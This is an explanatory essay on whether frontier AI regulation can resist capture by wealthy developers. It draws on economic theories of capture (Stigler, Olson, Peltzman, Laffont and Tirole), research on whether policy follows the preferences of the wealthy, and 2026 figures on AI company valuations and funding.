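# Can frontier AI regulation resist capture when developers hold concentrated wealth?

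## What regulatory capture is, and how concentrated wealth in AI has become

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Economists and political scientists have looked for it in railways, trucking, banking and offshore drilling. Much of the modern literature goes back to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

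Frontier AI is a recent candidate for regulatory capture. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Governments are writing rules for these companies just as the companies, their founders and their investors have become extraordinarily rich. Some critics fear that this money will buy rules too weak to protect anyone, and others that it will buy rules so demanding that only the rich companies can comply.

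### A two-part test

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from influence that industry exerted on policymakers through particular mechanisms. The outcome can be the text of a law, how officials enforce it, or how a legislature designs the agency responsible for it, so capture is possible even under a strict statute if nobody applies it.

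By this standard, a bad AI law is not capture unless companies steered legislators toward it. Legislators may have misunderstood the technology or rushed to respond to an accident. Industry influence alone is not capture either. For example, a developer's engineers might tell a regulator that a proposed safety test cannot detect the danger it targets, and the regulator might substitute a better one. The company would have changed the rule, and perhaps saved money, but the public would have gained. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable because companies hold technical knowledge that officials lack, and they think this matters particularly in AI.

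Capture is hard to establish. Counting lobbyists or donations is not enough, because the count measures the industry's effort but not whether that effort changed policy. A researcher also needs some idea of what policymakers would have done without the industry's influence, and a reason to think the public would have been better off as a result.

Many disputes are hard to resolve at that last judgement because there is no agreed public interest in AI regulation. The policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 distinct goals for it, including harm prevention, innovation and legal certainty. For example, someone who cares most about catastrophic misuse will see a legal exemption for open-source models, which anyone may download and modify, as a loophole and, if companies lobbied for it, as capture, while someone who cares most about competition will see it as a defence against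 capture. They can agree on every fact about who met whom and still disagree about whether it is capture. Companies also accuse each other of capture, and Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of these accusations, which tend to suit the accuser's own interests.

The concept of capture still has uses. Almost everyone counts catastrophic accidents, financial crises and monopolies as bad outcomes, and the older literature relies heavily on such cases. Where people disagree about the public interest, researchers can still check whether policy moved towards the industry's position after the industry pressed for it. Such a shift doesn't prove capture, but people with different values can agree on whether it happened.

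### Rules that are too weak, and rules that shut out competitors

In weakening capture, rules end up absent, diluted or unenforced. Lobbying over the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is an example of an attempt. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies pushed for a broad open-source exemption and higher compute thresholds. A compute threshold is the amount of calculation used in training above which a model counts as advanced and its developer takes on extra duties, so a higher threshold covers fewer models. This lobbying would amount to capture only if it changed the final text and the public was worse off as a result.

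Entry-barrier capture produces rules that protect established firms from competitors. Stigler meant this kind of capture, and so do most commentators who use the term about AI. The usual worry is licensing, under which a company may not train or release a model without a regulator's permission. If an application takes a year and a large compliance department, a start-up may not survive a process that a company with thousands of employees can afford. A large developer can also gain the same protection less visibly, by persuading legislators to write its existing safety practices into law. It then has little more to spend, while its competitors must pay to catch up.

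Another of the experts thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, because the cost already keeps newcomers out. This is a good argument about companies that want to build the largest models from scratch, but a much weaker one about companies that adapt somebody else's open model, or that stay a year behind the leaders and sell cheaply. Compliance costs that look trivial beside a billion-dollar training run would be significant for these smaller-budget companies, which may be the competitors an established developer has most reason to fear.

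A single law can have both problems. Some companies in Europe wanted to move legal duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. Such a law would be lenient towards the firms best placed to fix a dangerous model and burdensome for much smaller ones. A law can therefore be expensive to comply with and still be weak. A developer's public support for a rule is also weak evidence of the rule's merit, since the developer could support it out of real concern about safety, because it is mild, or because it hurts a competitor.

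### The size of the fortunes

By late 2026, three frontier developers or their parent companies were each worth more than $1 trillion. Anthropic held the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. It puts SpaceX at about $1.95 trillion, including its rocket and satellite businesses as well as xAI. OpenAI, which is still private, reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Google and Meta train their models inside older and very profitable advertising businesses, so their market values don't show how much of their worth depends on AI.

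Such numbers are uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, valued Anthropic at only about $1.1 trillion the day after its debut, at $85 a share. The fall in the share price explains little of the gap between this estimate and the Straits Times figures. The lower estimate implies roughly 13 billion shares, while the Straits Times figures imply roughly 18 billion. Anthropic's own filing fits the larger count better. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, used it to calculate a total of about 16.9 billion shares in June, assuming all of Amazon's convertible notes turn into stock, and the company has issued more since. The lower estimate probably leaves out securities that have not yet become ordinary shares.

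The same few companies have taken a large part of the world's venture capital, or private investment in young companies. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) puts the worldwide total at $332.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $227.4 billion in the second. OpenAI alone raised $122 billion in the first quarter, slightly more than all venture-backed companies worldwide raised in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second quarter. AltAssets' *AI megadeals helped global VC investment surge to record $330.9bn in Q1* (2026), which reports KPMG's earlier count, lists another $30.6 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for xAI in the first quarter. These four rounds total $237.6 billion, or about 42% of all venture investment in the half-year. Worldwide venture investment then fell to $170.9 billion in the third quarter, by KPMG's count, still more than in any quarter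 of 2025.

Their share of AI investment in particular is harder to measure. Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, reports that AI companies took 82.7% of the $515.8 billion of US venture deals in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $427 billion, and the four rounds equal 56% of it. Because the comparison mixes data from two sources, the 56% is only reliable as "more than half". The comparison also leaves out what Google, Meta and Microsoft spend on AI from their own profits. Including that spending would make the three developers' share smaller.

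### Company money, personal fortunes and paper wealth

A company can spend its revenue and the cash it raises from investors, but not its valuation. Anthropic's recent IPO and the private share sale alongside it generated about $119.5 billion before expenses, including proceeds from shares its founders sold, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The buyers in the private sale were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other chip companies. Several of them sell hardware or computing to AI developers, so they have their own stake in how governments treat those developers.

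US law bars a company from giving money directly to a federal candidate. The company can still pay lobbyists, fund research, join trade associations and give without limit to a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Most of the new capital will presumably go on chips and data centres. But a thousandth of $119.5 billion is about $120 million, so political spending on that scale would barely reduce the money available for computing.

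Individuals have more freedom because they can give to candidates directly, within legal limits, and to super PACs without limit, and they don't need a board's approval. InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026) reports *Forbes* magazine's ranking for 1 December 2026, which lists the five richest people in the world as Elon Musk of SpaceX ($890 billion), Jeff Bezos of Amazon ($377 billion), Google's founders Larry Page ($244 billion) and Sergey Brin ($225 billion), and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta ($218 billion). Each made his fortune largely in a company that now builds frontier models or, in Amazon's case, holds a large stake in a developer. Together they have about $1.95 trillion of the top ten's $2.8 trillion. Much of that wealth comes from cars, shopping and advertising and would survive a strict AI law quite well, so they have less motive to fight such a law but could still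 afford to.

Most of it is also paper wealth, meaning unsold shares valued at today's price, which can change quickly. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, lost $44 billion in about a month when its stock fell by a quarter. Brin gained more than $10 billion in a day, according to Kommersant's *Forbes* (2026), a newspaper report on the magazine's live ranking. To spend such wealth on politics, an owner has to borrow against the shares or sell them. Selling usually means paying tax and may push the price down.

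Anthropic's seven founders show how far paper wealth can exceed cash. Quiroz-Gutierrez values each founder's remaining stake at about $20 billion, but each raised only about $280 million before tax by selling stock in the IPO, equal to 1.4% of the remaining stake's value. That value is therefore a poor guide to what a founder could put into next year's elections, though the IPO proceeds alone would still make anyone a major political donor.

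Unsold shares also give their holders power through votes. Anthropic's seven founders hold roughly a tenth of its equity and 50.1% of its shareholder votes. Together, they can outvote everyone else on a question put to all shareholders, though this majority does not necessarily give them control of the board.

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, though the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and not legally binding. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has already moved 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts. Lichtenberg notes that Amodei no longer owns those shares but still votes them. The company has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Charities in the United States may not take part in election campaigns, but they may pay for research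 and policy work. If the founders keep their promise, much of this wealth could no longer be spent on elections but could still fund the experts whom regulators consult.

Amazon and Google have the largest financial interest in Anthropic, with stakes worth about $316 billion between them. That is more than twice the founders' combined $142 billion, and no venture firm owns more than 5%. Google both profits from Anthropic's success and competes with it, which is one reason to be careful about treating concentrated wealth as a single political force. Wei and colleagues found that AI companies want different and sometimes opposing policies. Companies that spend against each other may partly cancel out each other's influence, but this is least likely on a rule that would cost all of them money.

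### Who can compel a developer

As of December 2026, only some of the oversight of these companies has legal force. At the federal level, the United States relies on voluntary commitments, most recently the White House accord of September 2026. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and its attorney general can seek penalties in court. New York has passed a similar law. The EU AI Act reaches furthest. Under it, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, restrict a model or order it off the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks, mostly depend on developers' consent for access and usually cannot block a release. None of these arrangements requires a developer to get a regulator's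 permission before releasing a general-purpose model.

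## How a large financial stake turns into influence over a regulator

Companies and the public both have a stake in what a regulator does, but companies usually press harder. The standard explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups mostly don't act on their common interests. Suppose a million people would each gain $10 from a better rule. Each gets the $10 whether or not they helped to win it, and one person's help barely changes the odds. A self-interested person therefore does nothing, and the rule may never come even though all of them want it. Olson thought that a large group organises only if someone can force its members to contribute or offer them a separate benefit for joining.

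A small group can overcome the free-rider problem because one member may gain enough to pay for the whole campaign. Lecture slides from UC San Diego give the example of the US sugar programme, worth $2.5 billion to growers by the slides' figures. Seventeen plantations in Florida grew more than half of the sugar, so each gained about $73.5 million and had good reason to pay lobbyists even if the other 12,983 growers gave nothing. Spread over the whole US population, $2.5 billion is less than $10 a person, which is too little to justify spending much time opposing the programme.

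The size of each member's share also affects how much the group spends. A plantation with 2.9% of the benefit will spend another dollar on lobbying only if the dollar brings the industry at least $34, because the other growers get the rest. A company with a third of its industry needs the dollar to bring the industry only $3. In theory, frontier AI is about as easy to organise as an industry can be, because it has only five main American developers. The people whom a badly tested model might harm are among the hardest to organise, since most of them don't know in advance that they will be harmed.

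### What politicians can sell

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, built on Olson by asking what an organised industry would want from the state and what it would offer in return. Only the state can legally coerce people, and Stigler treated that power as something politicians supply in exchange for votes and resources, including campaign money and jobs for party workers. Voters could punish a politician for such deals, but each voter loses little from any one deal and has a single vote to cover dozens of policies. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries therefore faces determined opposition from all ten and gains little support from anyone else.

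Stigler thought an industry would usually rather have control over who may enter its market than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines and had not let any new trunk airline start since the board was created in 1938.

Stigler's best statistical evidence concerns state limits on truck weight in the early 1930s, when railways were trying to hold back a new competitor. Across 48 states, the limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (trucks competed mainly over short distances) and where the roads were good. These three factors explain about half of the variation between states. Good roads are also a legitimate reason to allow heavy trucks, so organised interests account for only part of this pattern. Stigler admitted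 that a second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weak results.

This is thin support for Stigler's claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of his article. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), Posner called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one available, but found significant weaknesses in its theory and evidence.

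The economist Sam Peltzman published a more moderate version of George Stigler's theory of regulation in 1976. In Peltzman's version, a politician wants support from both producers and consumers. Raising a regulated price wins support from producers and loses it among consumers, so the politician raises it only until the next increase would lose as much support as it wins. The price ends up between the competitive level and the monopoly level, so the industry gets only part of what it wants, and less if consumers organise well. Peltzman has since added that a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples: the US requirement to prove new drugs safe and effective, which established companies can afford more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose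 costs led many smaller banks to exit.

### What the agency knows and the legislature doesn't

Stigler and Peltzman do not explain why Congress would let an agency favour a company when it could cut the agency's budget or reorganise it. Laffont and Tirole explain this in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, published as a journal article in 1991) by assuming that the agency knows things Congress does not, so Congress may not see the favouritism.

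Their model has three parties: Congress, an agency and a monopoly firm. The firm's technology may be efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which for certain. Congress reimburses the firm's costs and pays it a fee. An efficient firm can pretend to be inefficient, put less effort into cutting costs, and still collect the fee meant for a firm that had to work hard. R is the firm's gain from this pretence. The agency sometimes finds proof that the firm is efficient. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it finds and tell Congress it found nothing. If it reports the proof, Congress cuts the payment and the firm loses R, so the firm would pay the agency up to R to stay silent.

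Getting that money to an official is hard. Bribery is a crime, and a favour is usually worth less to the official than it costs the firm. Suppose only a fraction k of what the firm spends reaches the official as something of value, such as a future job. Then the most the firm can offer is worth kR to the official. Congress can compete with the offer by paying a reward, s, on top of normal pay whenever the agency hands over proof. The official has no reason to hide the proof if

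s ≥ kR

In an example with invented figures, an AI developer would gain R = $2 billion if an agency kept quiet about a failed safety test, because it could then sell a profitable model. Even if only k = 1% of what the developer spends on favours is of any value to the official, the reward for honesty must be at least s = $20 million to match what the developer could offer. That is 100 years' pay for an official who earns $200,000 a year, and no legislature would approve it.

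Most officials would presumably report the test result without being rewarded for it. Laffont and Tirole allow for this by assuming that a sense of public service lowers k, so a very conscientious official has a k close to zero. Two of their other assumptions fit AI less well. They assume that Congress wants only the public good, which they call an oversimplification, since companies can also influence legislators. They also assume that the agency's evidence is conclusive. The results of an AI safety test are often open to interpretation, and an official can help the developer by choosing the more favorable one without hiding anything.

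### Three ways to make honesty cheaper

If the government cannot afford the reward, it can reduce R. Cutting R from $2 billion to $200 million lowers the necessary reward to $2 million. In the model, Congress does this by reimbursing more of the firm's costs and paying a smaller fee, which makes the pretence less profitable but also gives the firm less reason to be efficient. The public therefore loses from the threat of capture even if no official ever takes a favour. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, finds the same logic in rigid bureaucratic rules. For instance, procurement rules often put price ahead of quality because anyone can check a price, while an official judging quality might favour a friend. A compute threshold for AI models similarly leaves officials little discretion over which models it covers, though it may cover the wrong ones as the technology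 changes.

The government can also reduce k by banning gifts or making officials wait before they join a company they have regulated. Cutting k to 0.1% would again reduce the reward to $2 million. Laffont and Tirole thought the hope of a later job was a much more common inducement than a cash bribe. They also noted that limits on such jobs are costly because expertise is scarce, and they quoted a scholar of administrative law who thought conflict-of-interest laws were almost impossible to enforce except against flagrant violations.

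The remaining option is to make sure someone else can reveal the information. Suppose ten people in separate organisations each hold proof of the failed test, and the developer must silence all of them. A reward of $2 million each would now be enough, because silencing one person would cost the developer $200 million and silencing all ten would use up the $2 billion. Some people, such as a journalist who wants the story or a competitor who wants the customers, need no reward from the government. Tirole recommends a free press, independent judges and official advocates for under-represented groups on similar grounds. This protection depends on the people who hold the proof being independent. If the developer pays all ten of them, or can stop them from publishing, they may provide little more protection than a single witness would.

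### Why companies spend so little on politics

In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that political spending in the United States was tiny compared with the value of the policies it was supposed to be buying. Economists now call this mismatch Tullock's puzzle, because if government favours are worth billions, companies should be spending billions to get them.

Political money may buy very little influence. The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued in 2003 that most campaign money comes from individuals who enjoy taking part in politics, and that donations have little detectable effect on how legislators vote. If they are right, the fortunes in AI matter less than they appear to.

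The model above suggests a less reassuring answer, because a firm only has to match what an official would lose by keeping quiet, rather than pay R. Suppose that, in the invented example, the reward for honesty is a promotion worth $50,000. With k at 1%, a favour costing $5 million would match it, and the developer would keep $1.995 billion of its gain. Threats can cost even less. A company that could obviously spend $100 million against a legislator may never need to spend it, and no campaign-finance record will show that the legislator gave way. Spending can therefore be low whether capture is complete or absent.

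### Rival groups, politicians' threats and public attention

Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, was more hopeful. In his 1983 theory, competition between pressure groups should make very wasteful favours hard to keep, because the people who pay for a favour push back against those who receive it. A wasteful favour costs the payers more than the recipients gain, and as that gap grows, the payers have more reason to resist and the recipients have less reason to push. This works only if the payers can organise, and Olson argued that they often can't.

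Opposing groups may also do more harm together than either would alone. Laffont and Tirole give the example of a factory whose pollution rises with its output. The owner profits when Congress is poorly informed about the factory's costs. Local environmentalists benefit too, because a poorly informed Congress orders less output, so both groups want the agency to stay silent. If society cannot do without the factory, better-organised environmentalists increase the owner's profit. The general result is that an interest group has more power when it wants information hidden than when it wants it disclosed.

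Politicians sometimes put pressure on companies. The legal scholar Fred McChesney argued in 1987 that politicians can threaten an industry with a costly rule and then collect support for dropping it. An outsider would see large donations followed by no law, just as with capture that weakens regulation, but in McChesney's case the companies would have preferred that nobody had proposed the rule. A large donation and a failed AI bill therefore don't show which of the two happened. It helps to know who approached whom, and whether the bill's sponsors ever meant to pass it. If the bill would have served the public, the public loses in either case.

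How much attention voters pay to an issue may matter more than any of this. In his 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the politics of corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because few voters cared and politicians deferred to the managers' expertise. They had much more trouble over executive pay, which made voters angry. The 2026 US elections help to test whether voters now pay enough attention to AI to have this effect. But voters who feel strongly that AI is dangerous may still have no opinion on how soon a developer must report a failed test. Companies could therefore lose the public argument over whether to regulate and still get favorable terms when the technical rules are drafted.

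### Influence without lobbying

A government may also defer to an industry that hasn't lobbied it. Political scientists call this structural power, and Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) is a classic statement of it. Private companies decide where to invest and whom to hire, but voters blame the government if growth stops. Officials therefore consider how companies will react before they propose a rule, and may decide not to propose it.

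In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm earns R only because Congress depends on its output. If Congress were willing to shut down any firm that claimed to be inefficient, an efficient firm would gain nothing by pretending to be inefficient, and in the simplest version of the model R would fall to zero. A government that relies on AI companies for economic growth or for its armed forces will find it hard to threaten to shut them down, and harder to do it. It could still block one developer's model and buy from another, so its dependence protects the industry more than it protects any single company.

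Deference that no company sought is not capture, though the resulting law may be just as weak. Such deference is hard to prove, because a government that gives way out of dependence acts much like one that has honestly concluded that growth is worth some risk. Companies can also invoke their structural power through ordinary lobbying, by warning that strict rules will drive investment abroad, which makes it harder to tell whether they sought the deference.

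### A few very rich firms that disagree

These theories explain influence mainly by what a company stands to gain, and only secondarily by its wealth. A company should be willing to spend up to its expected gain whether it is rich or poor, because it can borrow for a profitable campaign as it would for a factory. Stigler made this point about occupations, adding that income matters as a source of political funds only when capital markets work badly. In practice, few banks would lend for a lobbying campaign, so having cash probably does help. Great personal wealth also lets a founder spend on causes that bring no financial return, which a theory of profit-seeking firms does little to explain.

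Capture that weakens a rule should be most likely when the rule would cost every frontier developer money, especially if it is technical and voters aren't watching. The companies are few, each has a great deal to lose, and any one of them could pay for a campaign against the rule alone.

Entry-barrier capture is harder to predict. Established developers share an interest in keeping newcomers out, and a licensing regime would give them the control over entry that Stigler expected every politically powerful industry to seek. But he also found that political decisions tend to favour the smaller firms within an industry. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Start-ups and developers of open models may likewise have more political influence than one would expect from their revenues.

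Developers are likely to fight over a rule that would hurt some of them more than others. Tullock observed in 1967 that the time and money spent on such contests are a loss to society. But the public also benefits, because each developer has a motive to tell the regulator about its competitors' weak arguments and failed safety tests. Developers have little reason to report that a test they all rely on is worthless, because doing so would bring new costs on themselves as well.

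## Whether policy follows the preferences of the wealthy

If wealth buys influence, governments should respond more to what rich people want than to what everyone else wants. Political scientists have tested this prediction for two decades, mostly in the United States. Their best-known result is that ordinary Americans have almost no influence over federal policy, but critics have since given good reasons to think the data can't support such a strong conclusion. The data also include almost nothing about people as rich as AI company founders.

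### How researchers measure responsiveness

Most of this debate relies on a dataset built by the political scientist Martin Gilens. He and his assistants collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, Gilens estimated support among the poor, the middle and the affluent, defined as people at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles. He also checked whether the government made the change within four years, which it did in about a third of cases.

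The next step is a regression, which finds the line that best fits the data. In its simplest form the line is

chance of adoption = α + β × support

The slope, β, is the group's responsiveness score. If β is zero, a policy is no more likely to pass when everyone in the group supports it than when everyone opposes it. The baseline, α, is the chance of adoption when nobody in the group supports the policy. A positive slope shows that policy and the group's opinion are correlated, but not that opinion caused the policy.

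### The "oligarchy" result

In 2014, Gilens and Benjamin Page used these data to compare three possible influences on policy. They treated people at the 50th percentile as average citizens and people at the 90th as a proxy for economic elites. For interest groups, they compared how many powerful organisations supported each change with how many opposed it.

| | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested together | Chance of adoption, low to high support |
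|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 | about 30% throughout |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 | 18% to 45% |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 | 16% to 47% |

Low support among elites means that one in five favoured the change, and high support means that four in five did. Each of the three influences predicts policy when tested alone, but when Gilens and Page put them all in one regression, the coefficient for average citizens fell almost to zero. They concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence", and journalists asked whether the United States was an oligarchy.

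Gilens and Page acknowledge that average citizens often get the policies they want, but think this happens only by coincidence, because middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things. The three influences in their model together explain only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, which makes it hard to say that any of them dominates policy.

### Telling the middle from the affluent

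Across the 1,779 policies, support among middle-income people and support among the affluent have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Only the few policies on which the two groups differ can show which one the government follows. Some of the agreement is artificial, because both estimates come from the same survey question and odd wording can shift both at once. When Gilens and Page estimated and removed this shared error, the correlation fell to 0.78.

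In 2015, Omar Bashir of Princeton University tested whether Gilens and Page's method could miss real influence. Bashir simulated datasets in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20% of them, the regression still estimated average citizens' coefficient as close to zero. Gilens replied that the simulation was flawed. Bashir had turned a continuous outcome into a yes-or-no one, which shrank the true coefficient to 0.30, and had then kept only the 5% of simulated datasets that most resembled the real one. Without those two steps, fewer than 1% of the estimates were near zero. Gilens's argument is stronger because data like the real data would be rare if average citizens had that much influence, and discarding the other 95% of the simulations hides how rare.

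Bashir also looked at the 185 policies, about a tenth of the total, on which the middle and the affluent took opposite sides. The middle got its way on 47% of them. In 2017 Branham, Soroka and Wlezien likewise found that the middle won 47% of such disputes. These results are hard to reconcile with a government that ignores the middle, but they don't show equal influence either. When the two groups disagree, the middle is more often the side that wants no change, and about two-thirds of all proposals fail. A group that mostly defends the status quo should therefore win more than half of its disputes even if it has no influence.

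Gilens (2015), *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, a reply to the political scientist Peter Enns, argues that how often policy matches a group's wishes is not the right test of the group's influence. People who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no protection when the two groups disagree.

### How much depends on the model

Other researchers have studied the same question with different data and in other countries. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard, 2021) reviewed 25 studies containing 1,163 estimates. When researchers compared the rich with the poor, policy followed the rich more closely in about two-thirds of cases and the poor in 12%. When they compared the rich with middle-income people, policy followed the rich more closely in about 60% of cases and middle-income people in about 10%.

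The size of the gap depends heavily on the regression model. Some researchers run a separate regression for each income group, while others, including Gilens and Page, put several groups into one regression. The most extreme result is that policy moves with the preferences of the rich and against those of the poor. Elkjær and Klitgaard estimate that separate regressions produce this result 8% of the time and combined regressions 59% of the time. The milder result, that policy follows the rich more closely than the poor, is common with both methods, at 68% for separate regressions and 88% for combined ones.

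Defenders of the combined regression say it isolates each group's influence, while separate regressions only show whether policy matches preferences. But a combined regression can mislead when groups mostly agree and surveys measure one group's views more accurately. Affluent people tend to know more about politics, so their answers may contain less noise. Their estimated influence could then include influence that the groups share.

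The review also casts doubt on campaign money as the main cause of the gap. If it were, the gap should be widest in the United States, where private donors pay for elections. But the extreme result appears in about three in ten American comparisons and seven in ten elsewhere, perhaps partly because researchers studying other countries use combined regressions more often. The gap also isn't clearly larger on specific policies, which voters tend to notice less. This is weak evidence against Culpepper's argument that business does best when voters aren't watching, because pollsters seldom ask about rules that few people have heard of.

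### The 2026 reanalysis

Enns (2026) reanalyzed Gilens's data in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. In a 2012 book, Gilens had tried to avoid the correlation problem by keeping only policies on which two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. For the poor and the affluent, this left 723 policies. The coefficient was 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent, so the government seemed to ignore the poor completely. Enns argues that selecting policies this way helped create the result.

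Four invented policies show how that can happen:

| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 40% |

The chance of adoption rises with the poor's support both between A and B, which the affluent like more than the poor do, and between C and D, which the poor like more than the affluent do. Pooling all four policies hides both trends, because the policies that the affluent prefer start from a higher baseline and have less support among the poor. The average chance of adoption is then 40% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favour, so their opinion seems irrelevant. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

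Enns then allowed a separate baseline for the policies that the affluent prefer. The coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent, which looks like equal responsiveness.

The invented figures fit a government that weighs both groups equally and adds 10 points to the chances of anything the affluent prefer, but they fit a government that responds only to the affluent just as well. Enns found the same ambiguity in simulations. Even when he programmed the government to ignore the poor, his corrected method gave them a positive coefficient. He concludes that Gilens's data cannot show which income group the government responds to. He also rejects the combined regression of 2014 as a solution, because its results depend heavily on the estimate of shared survey error, which he thinks is too high.

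The higher baseline still needs explaining. On his Columbia University blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether it was close to what people had meant all along by saying that the rich rule (Gelman 2026, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated...”?*). Enns answered that it would be a different mechanism from responsiveness and might not be an advantage. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. Making the cut more likely would hardly have given the affluent what they wanted, since about 83% of them opposed it.

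That is a fair point about the affluent, but the baseline difference in adoption odds is too large to ignore. Enns estimates that if two policies have the same support among the affluent, the one the poor like less has about twice the odds of adoption. Enns suggests that organised interests, the super-rich or politicians' own views might explain this. If so, the income data mostly leave out the people with the real advantage.

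Enns also compared interest groups with the public as a whole. On a new scale, the coefficient was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such as unions. The difference between the public and business groups was not statistically significant. Public opinion therefore predicts policy. Enns and his opponents both find that the position of organised business does too, and for a question about AI companies, that agreement matters more than the dispute over income groups.

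### Billionaires

A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022. Enns's example of such a family is a couple who both teach in public schools in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page knew that such people were not really rich, but expected that using them as a proxy would understate the influence of the rich. They noted that in a 2011 survey the views of the top 2% of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10%, but at only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. But even the top 2% consists mostly of people with ordinary professional careers, so their views are weak evidence of what a billionaire wants.

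Income is also a poor measure of wealth. A founder with a modest salary and $20 billion in unsold shares could look ordinary in an income survey. In WealthPol's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?*, Elkjær wrote that he knew of no published study relating people's assets to how well policy represents them, because surveys rarely ask about both assets and policy views.

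Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright studied the very wealthy directly, interviewing people from roughly the wealthiest 1% or 2% of households around Chicago in a study published in 2013. About half had recently contacted a member of Congress, and about half of those contacts concerned fairly narrow self-interest. About 68% had given money to a political cause, and 21% had gathered donations from other people. Page and Bartels (2013) reported in *The 1% aren’t like the rest of us* that the group's policy views were very different from those of other Americans. They cautioned that the sample was small and came from a single metropolitan area.

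There are too few billionaires for researchers to learn much about them from this kind of survey. Page, Seawright and Lacombe searched the web for what the 100 richest Americans had said and done about several major policy issues over ten years for their book *Billionaires and Stealth Politics* (2018). According to Jacobin's *The Ultra-Rich Are Ultra-Conservative* (2019), 92% of them gave to a political cause between 2001 and 2012, and 36% hosted fund-raisers or gathered donations from others. Yet they rarely discussed policy in public, which Page and colleagues say makes their influence hard for voters to see or challenge. The three wrote in a summary quoted by Common Dreams (2018) that most US billionaires had given large sums to advance unpopular and very conservative economic policies.

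This is good evidence that billionaires try to influence policy, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. Gilens compared what different income groups wanted with what the government later did, but none of these researchers did the same for billionaires. The billionaires' silence may also not extend to AI, since several heads of AI companies often argue about regulation in public.

Enns recommends other methods, including field experiments. He also points to two 2025 studies, one by Teso on patterns in campaign donations and one by Malhotra, Margalit and Shi that measures small-business owners' preferences directly. Unlike income percentiles, donations at least provide a record of what particular rich people did.

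### What carries over to AI policy

Gilens's surveys ended in 2002, long before anyone proposed rules for frontier AI, so they apply to AI only indirectly. Even when 80% of the public wanted a policy change, the government made it within four years only about 43% of the time. When both the affluent and interest groups strongly supported a change, the figure was still only 56%. Since popular proposals often fail, the failure of a popular AI safety bill in Congress is, alone, weak evidence of capture.

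This bias towards the status quo helps those who oppose change. In the United States, which has no federal licensing regime, a developer that opposes binding rules only has to block them, while one that wants licensing to keep out competitors has to get a law passed. Weakening capture should therefore be easier there than entry-barrier capture. In Europe, where the AI Act is already law, the same bias makes it harder for a company to get its duties repealed, but it doesn't hinder a company that only wants regulators to enforce them slowly.

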